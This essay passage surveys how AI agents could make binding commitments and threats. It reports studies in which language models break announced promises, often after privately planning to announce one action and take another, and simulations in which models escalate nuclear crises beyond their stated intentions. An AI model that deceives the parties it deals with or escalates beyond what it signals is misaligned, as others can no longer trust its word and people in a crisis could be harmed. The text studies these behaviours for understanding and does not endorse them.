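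An automatic contract avoids some of these problems because it locks up money instead of controlling the agent. It can destroy the deposit if the incumbent accommodates, so nobody can release the incumbent for a fee. But the contract depends on a report of whether the incumbent fought, and the incumbent may be able to bribe whoever supplies that report.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a contract of this kind for AI agents. The agent acts through a program called the Airlock. With each proposed action, it submits a mathematical proof that the contract allows the action. The Airlock checks the proof and either carries out the action or returns the reason for refusing. When the agent proves that it has reached the agreed goal, the contract releases the payment from escrow without anyone's approval. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard, so the parties can leave finding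 proofs to an agent they don't trust.

The parties don't need to know what the agent wants, because it can act only through the Airlock. But they must trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of the world the agent's tools supply. If a booking system wrongly recorded a hotel room as reserved, a correct proof could release payment for a reservation that didn't exist.

Developers can also train an agent to keep its promises, but they can retrain it later, and outsiders can't see what the training achieved. Nobody can reliably read a neural network's future choices from its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Tests give only partial evidence. An agent that breaks 3 percent of its promises has about a 5 percent chance of passing 100 tests in a row, and it may behave differently in situations unlike the tests.

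A developer's reputation can support its agents' promises. Like Schelling's union that deals with many employers, a developer with many customers has more to lose than to gain from breaking one promise, unless the stakes are high enough. If its reputation is worth 50 in future business, the developer has reason to keep a promise when breaking it would gain 10, but not when breaking it would gain 100. Customers may also wonder whether a new version of the agent deserves the trust the old one earned.

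### Agents that nobody can read

*Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a taxonomy by Leskelä published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, examines how advanced AI systems might make binding commitments to one another. Early writers on AI safety often imagined such systems reading each other's source code. Leskelä doubts that this will work for systems built like today's, which may be as opaque to each other as human brains. They may even be worse than people at judging each other's honesty, since people share an evolutionary history and AI systems may have little in common. An agent could rebuild itself in a more readable form, but others would still have to check that it hadn't first set something up elsewhere.

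One substitute is an arbitrator, a much more capable system that the agents build together. It would examine each agent and report whether the agent meant to keep its word, but it wouldn't punish anyone. Leskelä isn't sure how much more capable it would have to be. Humans are far more capable than a small worm, yet biologists who have mapped all 302 of its neurons still can't explain most of what it does. Running the arbitrator might also take more resources than the agreements were worth.

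Agents could instead rely on chains of trust. If A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have a long history, A and C can make agreements through B. An owner could also appoint a delegate with different goals, as a firm might hire a manager to keep it in the market regardless of profits. But others would have to verify the delegate's goals, which may be no easier than verifying the owner's. Leskelä suggests training a delegate for a single negotiation and letting the other side watch the training.

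Simple automatic devices are the easiest to verify, but they can't represent complicated terms or adapt to events their designers didn't foresee. Leskelä finds serious drawbacks in every approach and expects commitment to be much easier for some pairs of agents than for others.

### Do language models keep their word?

Most current AI agents have none of these devices and can only announce what they will do. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models the rules of six games, told each model what it and the other players had publicly promised, and asked it to act. Nothing enforced the promises, and on average the models broke them in 56.6 percent of scenarios, with rates from 29 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

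These rates probably overstate how often models would break promises of their own, because the researchers assigned the promises and some made little sense. In one game, five people decide whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if fewer than half of them go. If just one other person plans to go, a player who has promised to stay at home can go anyway, gain 10 and hurt nobody. The models broke their promises 73 percent of the time when doing so was profitable and harmless, as in this example, and 38 percent of the time when it was profitable but would hurt the group. Most of the models usually broke promises without mentioning it in their explanations.

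In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write their own announcements. In each of ten rounds, five agents planned privately, announced their actions in turn, and acted after seeing all the announcements. They could remember how much they had trusted each other. The table gives each model's results in two games played with copies of itself.

| Model | Few announcements broken | Many announcements broken |
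|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (joint project) | 96.7% (restaurant bill) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (joint project) | 61.9% (finding a volunteer) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (shared fishing lake) | 98.6% (crowded bar) |

In the cases with the most broken announcements, more than 90 percent of the breaks followed a private plan to announce one action and take another. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteer game, where only 4.5 percent of its breaks followed such a plan. The models wrote these plans when prompted, so the plans may not show what caused the choice. The models were also instructed to give the intended action and the announcement separately, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

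Game theory explains some of the variation. In the restaurant game, five diners split the bill equally. A cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2, while an expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gains 5 in enjoyment and pays only 1.2 more, so a player who re-optimizes orders it whatever anyone has announced. If everyone does this, each diner gets 2, instead of the 3 they would get if everyone ordered the cheap dish. In the joint project, rewards depend on the lowest effort, so nobody gains by misleading the others.

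But Llama broke 98.4 percent of its announcements in the restaurant game by announcing expensive dishes and then ordering cheap ones. In groups of five Llamas, each earned 2.99. The rate of broken announcements is therefore a poor indicator of whether a model is exploiting anyone.

The harm was clearer when models were mixed. A single Llama among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 a round while they earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents it earned 0.02 while they earned 2.62. Llama tended to order a cheap dish after the others had announced cheap dishes, as if those announcements were binding. GPT-5.2 and Claude ordered expensive dishes whatever Llama announced. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after seeing everyone else's announcement.

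When GPT-5.2 and Claude played together, both began by announcing cheap dishes and ordering expensive ones. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing expensive dishes, which made their announcements warnings in Schelling's sense. They rated each other as more trustworthy, but they still earned only 2 a round.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether messages and contracts lead to better outcomes. It used a language model to turn known AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each with the structure of a simple game. Without added text, the six models in this test chose what was best for both sides combined 62 percent of the time. Adding text about a binding contract raised this by 3 percentage points, while adding text about a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised it by 31 points.

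In the scenarios based on Chicken, where two drivers crash unless one swerves, crashes rose from 6 percent to 38 percent with contracts and to 26 percent with messages. When models were told that the other driver would swerve, they often went straight, which is the best reply. A contract that bound both drivers to swerve would have prevented these crashes, but here the contract was only text in the prompt. The results therefore show how models react to a description of a commitment, not what enforceable contracts would achieve.

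### Simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, tested threats with much higher stakes. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

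Payne concluded that threats brought counter-escalation more often than compliance. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level moves. But those moves included strikes as well as threats, and an opponent that didn't de-escalate may have stayed at the same level rather than escalated. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

The rules probably contributed to this. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that backed down from a threat therefore lost territory immediately.

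The models also differed in when opponents could rely on their signals or past behaviour. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time. In the middle range, which included nuclear signalling, 70 percent of its actions went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all four against the other models. With a deadline it won six of eight, sometimes by escalating sharply against opponents that had predicted restraint. Payne suspects that its caution came from training. If so, the training did not commit it to restraint when it faced a deadline.

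Payne's simulation also included accidents, which could push a nuclear-level action further up the scale than the player intended. These accidents resemble Schelling's threats that leave something to chance. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident escalated a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) found much less nuclear use. It asked eight models to recommend one of five options in each of 76 crisis scenarios. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

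GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64 percent of Payne's games. These lasted about 16 turns on average, so a 2 percent chance in each turn would have led to nuclear use in about 28 percent of them. The rest of the difference may be because the benchmark has no opponent to respond to and no territory to win.

The models' answers in the benchmark were also unstable. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, some answers were nuclear and others were not. A state advised by such a model would in effect be following a random plan with odds it didn't know. Models also recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent).

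Developers have released newer models since these studies, so the exact rates are already out of date. Simulations like these can show that a model is capable of a behaviour and what makes it more likely, but not how often it would happen in a real crisis. Framing alone can change the results substantially. In Cobben and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas, both sides cooperated 47 percent of the time when the researchers presented the game as a realistic story. When shown only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium of mutual defection about 91 percent of the time.

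### Automating retaliation

Governments considered automating retaliation long before language models existed. The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. In principle, this makes the threat of retaliation more credible, because killing the leaders no longer prevents it.

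But the Soviet Union didn't tell the United States about the system. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) points out that secrecy defeats the purpose if the aim is to deter. The system was also meant to relieve Soviet leaders of the pressure to launch at an ambiguous warning before they lost the chance, which works even if the enemy doesn't know about it.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether people find automated threats more credible. They asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to attack its forces with missiles or strike aircraft. Respondents first read a vague version of the warning, then one of two explicit nuclear threats. In one, President Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other, a computer would launch automatically if it detected an attack.

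Respondents put the chance of a nuclear launch about 12 percentage points higher when a computer was in control than when Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing Russia's line, at 20 percent compared with 11 percent. After an explicit threat, 56 percent thought Russia would probably use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line, compared with 35 percent after the vague warning.

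Respondents in the first survey read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. A second survey of about 1,060 people left that sentence out, and a third used the milder wording with 117 members of Parliament. Schwartz and Horowitz found some evidence in all three that automation makes threats more credible or effective, but they call the evidence somewhat inconsistent. In the scenario, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real adversary might doubt that it was on, or suspect that Putin could still switch it off.

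Automation also creates a risk of accidents, and a human override may not prevent them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. An override can therefore make retaliation seem less certain to an enemy while doing little to prevent a mistaken launch.

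### Agreements, extortion and deadlock

In Schelling's example, the borrower couldn't make a binding promise to repay, so the lender refused a loan that would have benefited both sides. Leskelä notes that standard theories of international relations explain many wars similarly. States can't bind themselves to keep the peace, so they arm against each other and sometimes fight even when both would prefer an agreement. AI agents with better means of commitment might avoid some of these losses.

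The same means could make threats binding, but Leskelä expects them to help cooperation more. Verifying a complicated commitment often takes work by both sides, and the target of a threat has no reason to help. A kidnapper can't hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. Simple automatic devices are the exception, because they work better for destructive threats than for detailed agreements.

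That exception may be large. The incumbent's bond requires only that the entrant notice it. If automatic contracts make such bonds cheap to set up, extortionists will also be able to set them up cheaply.

More reliable commitments can also cause more deadlock. In Dutta's simple bargaining model, the risk of impasse is q², where q is each side's chance of being unable to back down. If better technology raised q from 20 to 60 percent, the risk of impasse would rise from 4 to 36 percent.

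The effect of a commitment depends largely on who can cancel it. Suppose the two parties can cancel it together but neither can alone. The borrower's promise would remain binding, because a lender who is owed 11 has no reason to release the borrower. The incumbent's threat of a price war would not, because after entry both firms would be better off cancelling it. Two agents that had locked in incompatible demands could also release each other, though they would still have to agree on a division. But the same rule would weaken threats that protect people, such as a threat to retaliate against an attack. An extortionist would also look for a device that didn't allow cancellation.
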